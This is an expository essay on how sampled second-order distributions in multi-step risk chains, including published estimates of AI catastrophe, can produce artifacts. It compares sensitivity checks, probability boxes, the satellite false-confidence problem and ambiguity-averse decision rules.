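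Nate Soares, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, instead took catastrophe as the default and asked what must go right to prevent it. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all six do is only 26%.

Sampling this version would give a result as bleak as Bates's was hopeful. Suppose survival requires four things to go right, and their probabilities are drawn independently from a log-uniform distribution between 10% and 100%. Then half of the sampled survival probabilities are below 1%, and an analyst could announce that we probably live in a world that is almost certainly doomed. Low values dominate whichever outcome she writes as a product, so she has to justify the form of the model before drawing conclusions from its typical result.

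Bates had several replies:

- Carlsmith's was the only published model with probabilities he could find, and people who believe in many routes to catastrophe should publish a model of their own.
- A model should multiply where several things must all happen and add where there are alternatives. Even in a mixed model, each route with several very uncertain steps would still tend to have a low risk.
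- The fund had asked about one kind of catastrophe. A fuller model might even lower that risk, for example if it gave more weight to people misusing AI deliberately.

The third reply led him to reword some of his claims to cover only a catastrophe of this kind. The second reply is correct about each route, but the total probability over many routes can still be high. He had also tested a shorter chain that merged two pairs of steps, which made very low products somewhat rarer but barely changed the geometric mean of odds. This is somewhat reassuring about the number of steps, but the test did not address missing routes.

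The Drake equation has the same weakness. Bates mentions a critic who objected that the equation shouldn't include a factor for habitable planets, because life might arise elsewhere. Extra factors in a chain can only add reasons for the result to be low, whereas allowing for another route can only add ways for it to be high.

### Two follow-ups from 2023

The next year, Bates used his survey to examine a different assumption, that the order of events doesn't matter. In the new model, an AI catastrophe happens only if it comes before a solution to the alignment problem and before any unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. He fixed each step's probability at its mean and sampled only the dates. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

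This time he started from 9.8% instead of 1.6% for the same survey. He said that using the mean step probabilities instead of sampling them made no difference to the result, which is true of the arithmetic mean if the steps are independent.

He sampled each date at random from all the answers to that question, so one draw could combine one respondent's date for catastrophe with another's date for solving alignment. Someone who expects AI to progress quickly may give early dates for both. Sampling the dates separately removes that correlation, which matters because the gap between the dates determines which comes first.

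Another team turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model in 2023. It includes a second-order distribution for the variation among experts, one of whom may put a probability at 15% while another puts it at 80%. At a workshop on the model, participants struggled with the step about large-scale damage because a single answer had to cover very different situations. Well-behaved AI might already be defending against misaligned AI, earlier accidents might have led to a strong response, or a dangerous system might appear too quickly for anyone to react. Each situation would also change the probability of the next step, the loss of human control, so an expert who gives one number for each step has to average over the situations correctly in their head.

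To handle disagreement between theories, the team treated whole models as competing experts and gave each a weight. This keeps together the step probabilities that belong to one view of the world, whereas Bates's sampling had separated them.

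## How to tell information from artifact

Suppose an analyst has a separate record for each step of a four-step chain. Each record covers 100 past cases in which the earlier steps had happened, and the next step followed in 30 of them. If she starts with equal weight on every frequency from 0% to 100%, the middle 90% of her distribution for each step runs from 23% to 38%. Multiplying the four lower ends together, and the four upper ends together, gives a range of 0.29% to 2.1% for the chain. If she instead draws the four frequencies independently from these distributions and multiplies them, the middle 90% of the products runs from 0.49% to 1.33%.

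The square-root law produces this narrowing, as it did in the four-step example. This time the analyst can defend it.

### What the records justify

Suppose each step's true frequency were 38.4%, which would make the chain's probability 2.2%. A record of 100 cases would then show 30 or fewer about one time in twenty, and four separate records would all do so about once in 160,000. The analyst can therefore set 2.2% aside because of how samples behave, which anyone could check with a loaded coin. In the four-step example, by contrast, all four step probabilities could be near 100% without any evidence being misleading.

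Her starting weights hardly matter either. If she begins with equal weight on the logarithm of the frequency, the sampled range is 0.44% to 1.2%.

She also needs the four records to be separate. If one agency compiled them all and tended to leave out cases that went badly, all four counts would be too low. If the errors were completely dependent, the middle 90% would be the 0.29% to 2.1% she got by multiplying the ends.

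If she can't say how the errors are related, she can widen each step's range until it has a 97.5% chance of containing the true frequency, which gives 21% to 41%. The chance that at least one of the four ranges misses is at most 4 × 2.5% = 10%, so she can be at least 90% confident that the chain's probability lies between 0.19% and 2.8%.

None of these ranges accounts for how the next case might differ from the recorded ones. If the records describe crises from before ballistic missiles, a thousand more cases from the same period would narrow the range without making it more relevant today.

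### A procedure for checking a sampled range

An analyst without such records can find out how much of her result comes from her own assumptions. She changes each choice that she can't defend and sees whether the result moves:

1. Change the scale. If she spread her weight evenly over the logarithm of a step probability, she spreads it evenly over the probability itself, or the reverse.
2. Move the floor, unless she can rule out smaller values.
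3. Split a step in two or merge two steps, keeping the limits for the whole chain the same.
4. Vary the dependence between her uncertainties, from independence to complete dependence.
5. Drop the most extreme respondents or cases.

The table shows the mean for the chain after each change, made one at a time.

| Change | Four records of 30 in 100 | Four-step example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.85% | 2.3% |
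| Other scale | 0.78% | 9.2% |
| Floor moved (from 0% to 10% for the records, from 10% to 0.1% in the example) | 0.85% | 0.044% |
| Every step split in two | 0.79% | 1.5% |
| Complete dependence | 0.97% | 10.9% |
| Five cases dropped from every record | 0.52% to 1.04% | nothing to drop |

For the split, each record shows that the first half of the step happened in 50 of the 100 cases and the second half in 30 of those 50. For the last row, the analyst removes either five cases in which the step happened or five in which it didn't, whichever moves the result further in the direction she is testing.

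The mean for the records stays within a factor of two, while in the four-step example it varies by a factor of about 250. If the 10% floor in that example is a hard limit, the analyst skips the second check, but varying scale and dependence together can still move the mean anywhere from 1% to 22%.

The sampled range in the four-step example suggested that even a 10% chance of catastrophe was improbable, since only 4% of the products were higher. That claim doesn't survive:

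| Chance that the product is above 10% | Independent | Completely dependent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-uniform steps | 4% | 25% |
| Uniform steps | about 30% | 49% |

She can still say that the product is between 0.01% and 100%, which she already knew from interval propagation. The analyst with the records can say that the probability is about 1% and very probably below 3%.

The survey about AI catastrophe fails the last check, because trimming the answers raised its headline from 1.6% to about 7%.

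A choice made for a reason doesn't need this procedure. If the records really are separate, an analyst can leave out complete dependence, and an analyst with a theory of why a probability is uncertain can keep the scale that follows from the theory. The procedure can't reveal an error in the chain itself, such as a missing route to the catastrophe, because every row of the table multiplies the same steps.

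### Probability boxes

Trying a few alternative distributions may miss the worst one. A probability box encloses every distribution compatible with what the analyst knows, so she can calculate the extremes among all of them.

For each value, an ordinary distribution gives the chance that the quantity is at or below it, and a probability box gives lower and upper bounds on that chance. Suppose an expert says that a step's probability is between 10% and 100% and is equally likely to be above or below 32%. The chance that it is at or below 20% is then between 0% and 50%, because the expert hasn't said how the lower half is spread between 10% and 32%. The chance that it is at or below 50% is between 50% and 100%.

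Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, list five ways to build one. An analyst can:

- assume the shape of the distribution and give ranges for its parameters
- calculate the quantity from others that are easier to estimate
- update a whole class of starting distributions with the data
- work from constraints, such as the range or the variance
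- use measurements, allowing for their errors and for small samples

Even a vague constraint, such as that the distribution has a single peak, can narrow the box considerably.

For counts of cases, Gray and colleagues use a related object called a confidence box, which is bounded by two beta distributions. For a step that happened in 30 of 100 cases, one comes from updating a uniform prior on 29 successes and 70 failures, and the other from updating it on 30 successes and 69 failures. Multiplying four such boxes, with independent errors, gives a 90% range of 0.44% to 1.4%, close to the sampled range.

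The gap between the edges grows as the number of cases falls. Hellman's single crisis in three potential triggers gives a 90% range of 2% to 86%, compared with about 10% to 75% under the equal-weight rule. With no cases, one edge puts all its weight on 0% and the other on 100%, so the box is the interval from 0% to 100%.

The four-step example shows what each piece of knowledge adds:

| What the analyst knows about the steps | Chance that the product is above 10% |
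| --- | --- |
| Only the limits of 10% and 100% | 0% to 100% |
| The limits, and that her uncertainties are independent | 0% to 100% |
| Also that the mean of each step is 39% | 0% to at most 23% |
| That each step is log-uniform, but nothing about dependence | 0% to 50% |
| That each step is log-uniform and her uncertainties are independent | 4% |

In the first row, the box is the interval itself, as for a step with no recorded cases. Independence alone doesn't narrow the interval, because each step probability could be a fixed number, and fixed numbers are independent of each other. The third row uses Markov's inequality. If the products average 2.3%, at most 23% of them can reach 10%, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 2.3%.

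The 50% in the fourth row takes a little more work:

1. As before, each step lowers the product by between zero and one order of magnitude, with every amount equally likely.
2. The product is above 10% only if the four reductions add up to less than one order of magnitude, so they must average less than a quarter.
3. Take the group of samples in which this happens, and let its share of all samples be a. The lowest average reduction a step can have within that group is a/2, which it has if the group contains the step's smallest reductions.
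4. So a/2 can't be more than a quarter, and a can't be more than 50%.

The draws can be arranged to come as close to 50% as desired by pairing small reductions in some steps with larger ones in others, so that the total is always just under one. By the same argument, the middle 90% can reach as low as about 0.013% and as high as about 79%, compared with 0.11% and 9% under independence. In the last row, the two edges of the box meet, leaving only the sampled distribution.

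### Too wide, with edges that are too precise

A common complaint about such bounds is that they are often too wide to be useful. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues asked whether their pressure tank met a requirement that its failure probability be at most 1 in 10,000. If the parts fail independently, the chance that the tank meets the requirement is between 96.9% and 100%. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the chance is between 0% and 100%, which doesn't help an engineer decide whether to approve the tank.

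The width does show what information is missing, though. The range for the same tank narrows from 0–100% back to 88–100% when the analyst knows something about some of the dependences, such as that one correlation is between −0.2 and 0.2. In the four-step example, she could halve the range for the probability that the product exceeds 10% by justifying the log-uniform distributions. Learning only that the uncertainties are independent would not change that range.

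Some of an interval's width can come from the method. Baudrit and Dubois (2005), in *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation*, note that a probability box contains more distributions than the knowledge behind it allows, and that it can be very imprecise if the two curves that bound it are far apart. They still find it convenient, because two curves are much easier to handle than a whole family of distributions.

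The opposite complaint is that the limits of an interval are too precise. Someone who can't give an exact distribution for a step may be no better at giving exact limits. An upper limit of 100% can't be too low, but any other upper limit can be. If four steps each have an interval of 10% to 50%, raising the upper limits to 60% more than doubles the highest product, from 6.25% to about 13%.

An analyst can soften the edges of a range by giving several nested ranges, each with its own confidence. For example, an expert might be certain that a step's probability is between 10% and 100%, and 80% sure that it is between 20% and 50%. Mathematicians call such a set a possibility distribution. The numbers are still exact, but a small error in one of them no longer decides whether a result is possible.

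### Combining samples with ranges

In many chains, the analyst has good records for some steps and only a range for others. She can sample the steps with good records and carry ranges through for the rest.

Suppose two of the four steps have records of 30 in 100, and she knows only that the other two are between 10% and 100%. She draws thousands of pairs of frequencies for the first two steps, and the middle 90% of their products runs from 6.3% to 12.7%. She multiplies each product by the combined range for the other two steps, 1% to 100%, so a draw of 9% becomes a range of 0.09% to 9%. The chance that the product of all four steps is above 10% is then between 0% and about 33%, and the chance that it is above 12.7% is at most 5%.

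The choice of method matters once the ranges are nested. Baudrit and Dubois compare four:

- The hybrid method samples the quantities that have data. For the others, it takes the ranges that belong to the same confidence level and does the interval arithmetic, one level at a time.
- The method of independent random sets draws a confidence level separately for each quantity that has only ranges.
- The conservative version of that method assumes nothing about dependence and searches for the combination of weights that makes the chance in question as high or as low as possible.
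- The dependency-bounds method multiplies probability boxes with unknown dependence. It agrees with the conservative method for two quantities but can differ for more.

In a two-step estimate where each step has the nested ranges above, the product is at most 50% × 50% = 25% if both true values lie in their inner ranges. If only one does, the product is at most 50%.

| Method | Highest chance of a product above 25% | Highest chance of a product above 50% |
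| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | 20% | 20% |
| Independent random sets | 36% | 4% |
| Conservative random sets, or dependency bounds | 40% | 20% |

The hybrid method uses the inner ranges for both steps with a weight of 80% and the outer ranges for both with a weight of 20%. Independent random sets draw each step's level separately, which makes it more likely that at least one step falls outside its inner range but less likely that both do. Neither method is always more cautious. The hybrid method makes sense if one expert supplied the ranges for both steps and would probably be wrong about both for the same reason. Independent random sets suit ranges from unrelated sources. If the analyst can't tell which applies, the last row is the safe choice and has little downside here.

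### Poor tracking and safe satellites

Ignorance can also lower an estimated risk in a field with plenty of data. When another object is about to pass close to a satellite, the operator has to decide whether to move the satellite. The usual method puts a bell curve around the estimated positions of the two objects at their closest approach and calculates how much of the curve falls within collision distance.

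Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain that worse tracking can lower the computed probability of a collision. If the estimate is a near miss, the probability rises at first as tracking gets worse, because the objects may be closer than they seem. Past a certain point it falls, because the distribution of possible positions spreads out and puts less weight on the small region where the objects would collide. Engineers call this probability dilution, and taken at face value it implies that tracking a satellite badly can make it safer.

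If the uncertainty in the distance between two objects is ten times their combined size, the computed probability of collision can't exceed 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. The operator is then at least 99.5% confident of safety whether or not the objects are about to collide. Balch and colleagues write that the ratio is typically above ten, since satellites measure a few metres and the uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres.

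Operators know about this problem. A NASA group treats a computed probability above 0.044% as high risk, but even this low threshold misses more collisions as uncertainty grows. It would catch about 91% of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined size, 65% at twenty times, and none above about 34 times. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, accept the collision probability as the standard measure but concede that it can produce a false sense of safety.

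Balch and colleagues contrast this with a case where more spread does make a satellite safer. Suppose two objects are certain to collide unless something changes their paths, and one has a broken thruster that can only push it in a random direction. The harder the thruster pushes, the more likely the objects are to miss. The spread in this case is in the path itself, whereas in the tracking problem it is in the operator's knowledge of a path that is already fixed.

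### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues then proved a general result about any method that turns data into an ordinary smooth probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For any true value of that quantity, and any level of confidence short of 100%, there is a false claim to which the method will almost always give at least that much confidence.

The proof takes a region around the true value that is small enough to get almost no probability from the distribution. The claim that the value lies outside this region is false but gets nearly all the probability. A commenter in the online discussion *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* saw nothing paradoxical in this. If you draw a small enough circle around a bullet hole, you would have been almost certain before the shot that the bullet would land outside it.

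This is a fair description of the proof, and the theorem shows only that such claims exist. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) grants that their existence alone may not be a serious concern, but warns that an analyst who doesn't know which claims are affected is at risk. The affected claims include one that people care about, "these satellites will not collide."

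Statisticians disagree about how to fix the problem. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute it to combining equal starting weights with a quantity, such as distance, that isn't a simple sum of the things measured. In their example, two satellites collide if they come within 2 units of each other. The true distance is 1.99, the tracking error is 2.5, and the measured distance is 5. The usual method gives a collision a probability of just under 5%. Their alternative, designed so that its ranges contain the true value at the stated rate, gives it a confidence of 22%.

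In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) showed that the alternative fails for other claims. If the true distance is 2, the alternative tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. They add that a confidence box for yes-or-no data has the same problem, so the boxes for 30 cases in 100 have it too. Nested ranges avoid it as long as each range contains the truth at its stated rate.

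Balch and colleagues propose such a method for satellites, similar to interval propagation. The operator draws a 99.9% confidence region around each object and moves the satellite whenever the regions overlap. By the Fréchet inequalities, both regions contain their objects' true positions at least 99.8% of the time, however the tracking errors are related, so the rule misses at most about 0.2% of collisions.

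### How far the comparison with chains goes

The four-step example also shows dilution. The less informed analyst, with her floor of 0.1%, got a mean about 50 times lower because her log-uniform distributions put less weight on cases where all four step probabilities are high. With uniform distributions, the same floor lowers the mean by only about a third, so most of the dilution comes from the log scale. A quick test for dilution is to ask whether knowing less would lower the estimate.

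The theorem doesn't cover that example. It is about how often a method would mislead someone who collected the data repeatedly, and the analyst in the example has no data.

False confidence does affect chains with measured steps, though the problem can be mild there. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) considered estimates with normally distributed errors and equal starting weights. He proved that a false claim is affected if it covers everything outside a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the true value is on the region's edge. The combinations of step probabilities whose product is at least a given value form a convex region, so the affected claim is that the chain's probability is lower than it really is.

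Suppose the error in each of four steps is normal, with a standard deviation of 15% of the step's value, about what an estimate from 30 cases in 100 would have. The analyst will then give that false claim a probability of about 56% on average, compared with 50% for a single step. If the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale, the effect disappears, because the logarithms add and Martin reports that claims about such sums are safe.

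With very little data, the effect can be large. In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) estimated the upper limits of two uniform distributions from one observation each and multiplied them. The true product was 10. In essentially every simulated data set, their method gave less than a 50% probability to the range from 4 to 16. For a single upper limit with a true value of 1, it gave less than a 50% probability to the range from 0.7 to 1.3 in over 80% of data sets.

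The same commenter made a stronger argument for the usual method than the bullet hole, which is that someone who knows nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely because collisions are rare for any given pair. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) agrees that there is no false confidence if the starting probabilities are real and not just a default. A satellite operator could base them on how often objects pass at various distances. An analyst estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a chain of steps would need a similar reason to think that very low step probabilities are common, and the log-uniform distribution doesn't supply one.

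Satellite operators can also compare the probabilities they compute over many close approaches with the number of collisions. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the sum of the computed probabilities may not match the long-run frequency of collisions. Nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a bias of this kind in a multi-step estimate would show up only when someone changes the assumptions.

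## What each result implies for a decision

A government may have to act on an estimate that nobody can check. Suppose it can eliminate the risk in the four-step example by buying a precaution that costs 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy.

### One precaution and four means

An expected-utility maximizer assigns each outcome a number, its utility, for how good or bad it is, and picks the option with the highest average utility. If she counts the whole loss as 100, the precaution lowers her utility by 5 for certain. Doing nothing lowers it on average by 100 times the probability of the catastrophe, so she buys the precaution if that probability is above 5%. By the collapse argument, she needs only the mean of a second-order distribution to decide.

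If she samples independent log-uniform steps, the mean is 2.3% and she declines. If she samples independent uniform steps, the mean is 9.2% and she buys. With complete dependence she buys in either case, because the mean is 10.9% for log-uniform steps and 22% for uniform ones. The limits on the steps are the same in all four cases, so her decision depends on the distribution and the dependence she assumes.

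Less drastic changes can also affect her decision. Lacki's log log prior gives a mean of 5.3%, which is just enough to buy, but log-uniform steps that move together in pairs give only 4.6%, which is too low. If she is unsure whether log-uniform steps are independent or completely dependent, she should buy once she puts the chance of complete dependence above about 31%.

### Planning for the worst case

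A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961 suggests why someone might not want to act on a mean. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a version in which an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. People often prefer a bet that pays if a ball drawn from the urn is black to one that pays if it is red. They also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite. In both cases people choose the bet whose odds they know.

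*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) accounts for such choices by giving the person a set of probability distributions instead of one. She works out each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is why the rule is called maxmin. A bet on red might have no chance of winning, while a bet on black always has a 1/3 chance, so she bets on black.

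Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as if she follows this rule. One condition, about hedging, is that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes tossing a coin to choose between them at least as much as either one. A bet on either red or yellow might have no chance of winning, but tossing a coin to choose between the two bets gives a 1/3 chance whatever the ratio of red to yellow. Another condition is that mixing two options with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, never changes which one she prefers.

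To apply the rule to the four-step example, let the set contain every probability from 0.01% to 100%. In the worst case, doing nothing costs 100 and the precaution costs 5, so she buys it. She would buy it at any price below 100.

Only the upper limit affects this decision. If each step had an upper limit of 50%, the chain's would be 6.25%, and she would still pay 5%. If each had an upper limit of 45%, the chain's would be 4.1%, and she would decline. The decision would therefore depend on whether an expert said 45% or 50%, even if the expert couldn't tell the two apart.

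### Mixing the worst and best cases

A less pessimistic version of the rule puts a weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best. Doing nothing then has a cost of

w × 100 + (1 − w) × 0.01

which is more than 5 if w is above about 5%. When the interval runs from nearly 0% to 100%, the weight on the worst case is in effect the probability of the catastrophe. Someone who weights the two cases equally acts as if the catastrophe had a 50% chance, and neither the interval nor the evidence behind it tells her which weight to use.

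It is also hard to infer the weight from what people do. A weight of 10% with an upper limit of 50% leads to nearly the same choice about the precaution as a weight of 5% with an upper limit of 100%. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, used a person's preferences to derive the range of probabilities she perceives, separately from her attitude to that range, and gave conditions under which she follows the weighted rule. Hill (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, proposed a broader family of such rules in which both the range and the attitude can be identified. He allowed for attitudes other than pessimism partly because of experimental evidence that people don't always dislike unknown odds.

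### Requiring every distribution to agree

By contrast, in Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The precaution is better than doing nothing if the catastrophe's probability is above 5% and worse if it is below. The interval contains probabilities on both sides of 5%, so she prefers neither option. The same is true if the precaution costs anything between 0.01% and 100% of the loss.

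Bewley then assumes what he calls inertia, which means that people keep what they have unless they prefer an alternative. A government without the precaution would not buy it, while one already paying for it would continue, even if both had the same information. Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. Without inertia, someone who chose haphazardly among options they couldn't compare could be led through a cycle of trades and lose a little money on each round.

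The rule is more useful when the range is narrower. For the chain with four records of 30 cases in 100, the range that allowed for any dependence between the errors was 0.19% to 2.8%. Every value in it is below 5%, so an analyst who takes it as her set should decline the precaution.

### Disliking the spread

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that lies between using the mean and using the worst case. They objected to maxmin, the worst-case rule, partly because its set of distributions mixes up what a person believes with how cautious she is. If she uses a larger set than someone else, she may know less or be more careful. If the set reflects only her information, maxmin always requires extreme caution.

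Their rule has three stages:

1. For each candidate value of the unknown probability, calculate the expected utility of the option.
2. Apply an increasing function φ to each result.
3. Average the transformed results, using the weights of the second-order distribution.

If φ is a straight line, only the mean matters and the person maximizes expected utility. If φ is concave, flattening out as outcomes improve, she dislikes the spread, because very bad results lower the average more than equally extreme good ones raise it.

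One concave choice is φ(U) = −e^(−kU), where U is 0 for no loss and −1 for the whole loss, and k measures how much she dislikes spread. Klibanoff and colleagues showed that an exponential φ fits someone whose attitude to unknown odds doesn't change when every outcome improves by the same amount. Take k = 5 and a risk that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%:

1. The expected utilities are −0.01 and −0.19.
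2. Applying φ gives −e^0.05 = −1.051 and −e^0.95 = −2.586.
3. Their average is −1.818.
4. A sure loss c is equally bad if e^(5c) = 1.818, so c is 12.0%.

She would pay 12% of the loss to remove this risk, although its mean is 10%. For the two other pairs of urns with a mean of 10%, she would pay 10% when the risks are 9.9% and 10.1%, and 54% when they are 0.1% and 99.1%. An expected-utility maximizer would pay 10% in all three cases.

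For the four-step example, the table gives the most she would pay to remove the risk.

| Distribution of the steps | Expected-utility maximizer | With k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-uniform, independent | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Uniform, independent | 9.2% | 13% |
| Log-uniform, complete dependence | 10.9% | 33% |
| Uniform, complete dependence | 22% | 47% |

Her dislike of being unsure of the probability barely helps her if she has sampled independent log-uniform steps, because the sampling removes nearly all of the high products that this dislike would act on. k would have to be slightly above 10 for her to buy the precaution at 5%. Someone that cautious would pay 93% of the loss to remove a risk that is equally likely to be 0% or 100%.

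Any artifact in the second-order distribution therefore carries over to smooth ambiguity aversion, which can enlarge it. The highest figure is about 10 times the lowest for the expected-utility maximizer and about 16 times with k = 5. As k grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin, and the shape of the distribution between its limits stops mattering. But even a decision-maker with k = 100 would pay only 78% of the loss for independent log-uniform steps, compared with almost 100% under maxmin.

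Economists have used this kind of aversion in work on climate policy. In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni used data from an expert elicitation about climate catastrophes to separate the effect of people's aversion from the effect of disagreement among models. A reader who distrusts the elicited disagreement can therefore see how much depends on it. But, as with surveys, disagreement among experts can be a poor measure of the uncertainty the aversion is supposed to respond to.

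### What an investigation is worth

Before paying for the precaution, the government could study one of the steps. The value of that study is the average improvement it would make to the government's decision, and calculating that average requires a second-order distribution.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers expected utility for someone who maximizes it using a single probability distribution. Without the information, she has to choose a single action to cover all possible findings, so the best she can get is the highest of the actions' averages. With it, she can choose the best action for each finding, and the average of those best results is at least as high.

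Suppose an investigation would reveal the exact probability of the first step, and the analyst has sampled independent log-uniform steps:

1. The other three steps have a combined mean of 39% × 39% × 39%, or about 6.0%. If the first step turns out to be x, the chain's probability is 6.0% of x.
2. This is above 5% only if x is above about 84%, which has a chance of 7.7%.
3. In those cases the government buys the precaution after all and is better off by 0.47% of the loss on average.
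4. The investigation is therefore worth 7.7% × 0.47%, or about 0.036% of the loss.

The same calculation for the other assumptions gives very different answers. Under complete dependence, learning one step reveals all four.

| Distribution of the steps | Decision without the study | Chance that the study changes it | Value of the study, as a share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-uniform, independent | Decline | 7.7% | 0.036% |
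| Uniform, independent | Buy | 22% | 0.37% |
| Log-uniform, complete dependence | Buy | 67% | 2.8% |
| Uniform, complete dependence | Buy | 41% | 1.5% |

According to the EA Forum's *Value of information*, information is usually worth more when a person's probabilities are less settled. A chain of independent log-uniform steps can be an exception. Learning the first step's probability could put the chain's probability anywhere from 0.6% to 6%, but most of that range is below the 5% threshold for taking the precaution. An analyst who makes these assumptions will report that the risk is too low to justify the precaution and that there is little point in checking.

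She can't calculate the study's value from an interval alone. If the government would otherwise buy the precaution, finding that the chain's probability is close to zero would save the government nearly 5% of the loss, and finding a high probability would save nothing. The average saving is somewhere between the two and depends on how likely each finding is, which the interval doesn't specify.

The figures in the table can still be useful if the decision about the study is the same for all of them. A study costing 0.01% of the loss would be worth doing under each of the four assumptions, while one costing 1% would be worth doing only under complete dependence. All four are also upper limits, since a real study would not reveal a step's exact probability. (If high steps exactly offset low ones, the product is always 1% and the study is worthless, so even the cheap study rests on ruling that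 out.)

An estimate of the value of information is more trustworthy when its weights come from counts. In the wiring example, finding out who wired the house was worth about $7,000, based on an 18% chance that the bad electrician wired it. If local records showed that he had wired between 15% and 22% of houses, the value would be between about $5,900 and $8,000, so an owner could safely pay an inspector $500 to find out.

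### The case for ignoring the interior

Maxmin, the mixed rule and the unanimity rule all ignore how likely the values inside the interval are. When an analyst has only the limits, these rules keep weights she would have to invent from affecting the decision. If she had sampled independent log-uniform steps, those weights would have led the government to decide against the precaution.

Bewley offers a more general defence. He thinks it is foolish to ignore expected values when the probabilities are known and a gamble is repeated often, because the average result then comes close to the expected one. A catastrophe chain meets neither condition. Where probabilities are unknown, he sees no good argument that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options.

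Klibanoff and colleagues give a reason for caution even when the analyst has weights. Someone may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but consider this a much less informed guess than a 20% chance in a lottery. She may reasonably want to be more careful with the guess. They admit that whether she should be is debatable, but think many people would stand by such choices after reflection.

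### The case against

Worst-case reasoning can lead people to pay to remain ignorant. In an example from Bradley and Steele, 10 black and 10 white marbles are divided between two urns, ten in each, in unknown proportions. A fair coin toss determines which urn someone draws from. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the toss, the chance of black is exactly 50% however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

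Suppose a maxmin reasoner will learn which urn the coin picked before she has to bet. Whichever urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%. The worst case for the bet is a loss of 1, so she won't bet and gets 0. Since she can foresee this, she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told which urn it is.

Bradley and Steele consider it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only if another does better under every distribution in the set, and lets the person choose any of the rest. This rule sometimes permits paying to avoid evidence but never requires it.

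Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that people who prefer known odds may have to let irrelevant past spending affect their choices. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, someone can pay for an extra prize that he wins if the ball is yellow. He then learns that it is not yellow and chooses between betting on black and betting on red. To stick to his original preferences, he must bet on black if he didn't pay and on red if he did, although the payment no longer affects what he can win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't extend their criticisms to Bewley's approach.

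Maxmin creates a more practical problem for a catastrophe planner. Suppose there is a second danger that nobody can reduce, and its probability could also be as high as 100%. In the worst case the loss happens whether or not the government buys the precaution, so buying it only adds the cost. Under maxmin the government should refuse it at any price, however much it would reduce the first danger. The same is true if nobody can rule out that the precaution fails completely.

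Caution about unknown odds can favour doing nothing. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes the wish to avoid the worst outcomes from ambiguity aversion, which it describes as particular caution about actions whose possible outcomes have unknown probabilities. If a precaution is sure to work, only doing nothing has unknown odds. If it might not work, acting has unknown odds too, and a planner can no longer assume that avoiding unknown odds protects people.

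Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people prefer known odds in Ellsberg's experiment because they are used to situations where an opponent can manipulate the odds. If a thief carrying stolen nuclear material can watch several routes and pick the one with the fewest inspectors, his chance of getting through will be close to the highest in the planner's range, so she has good reason to plan for that figure. The failure rate of a warning satellite may be just as poorly known, but unless an opponent can tamper with the satellite, nobody is pushing that rate towards the top of its range.
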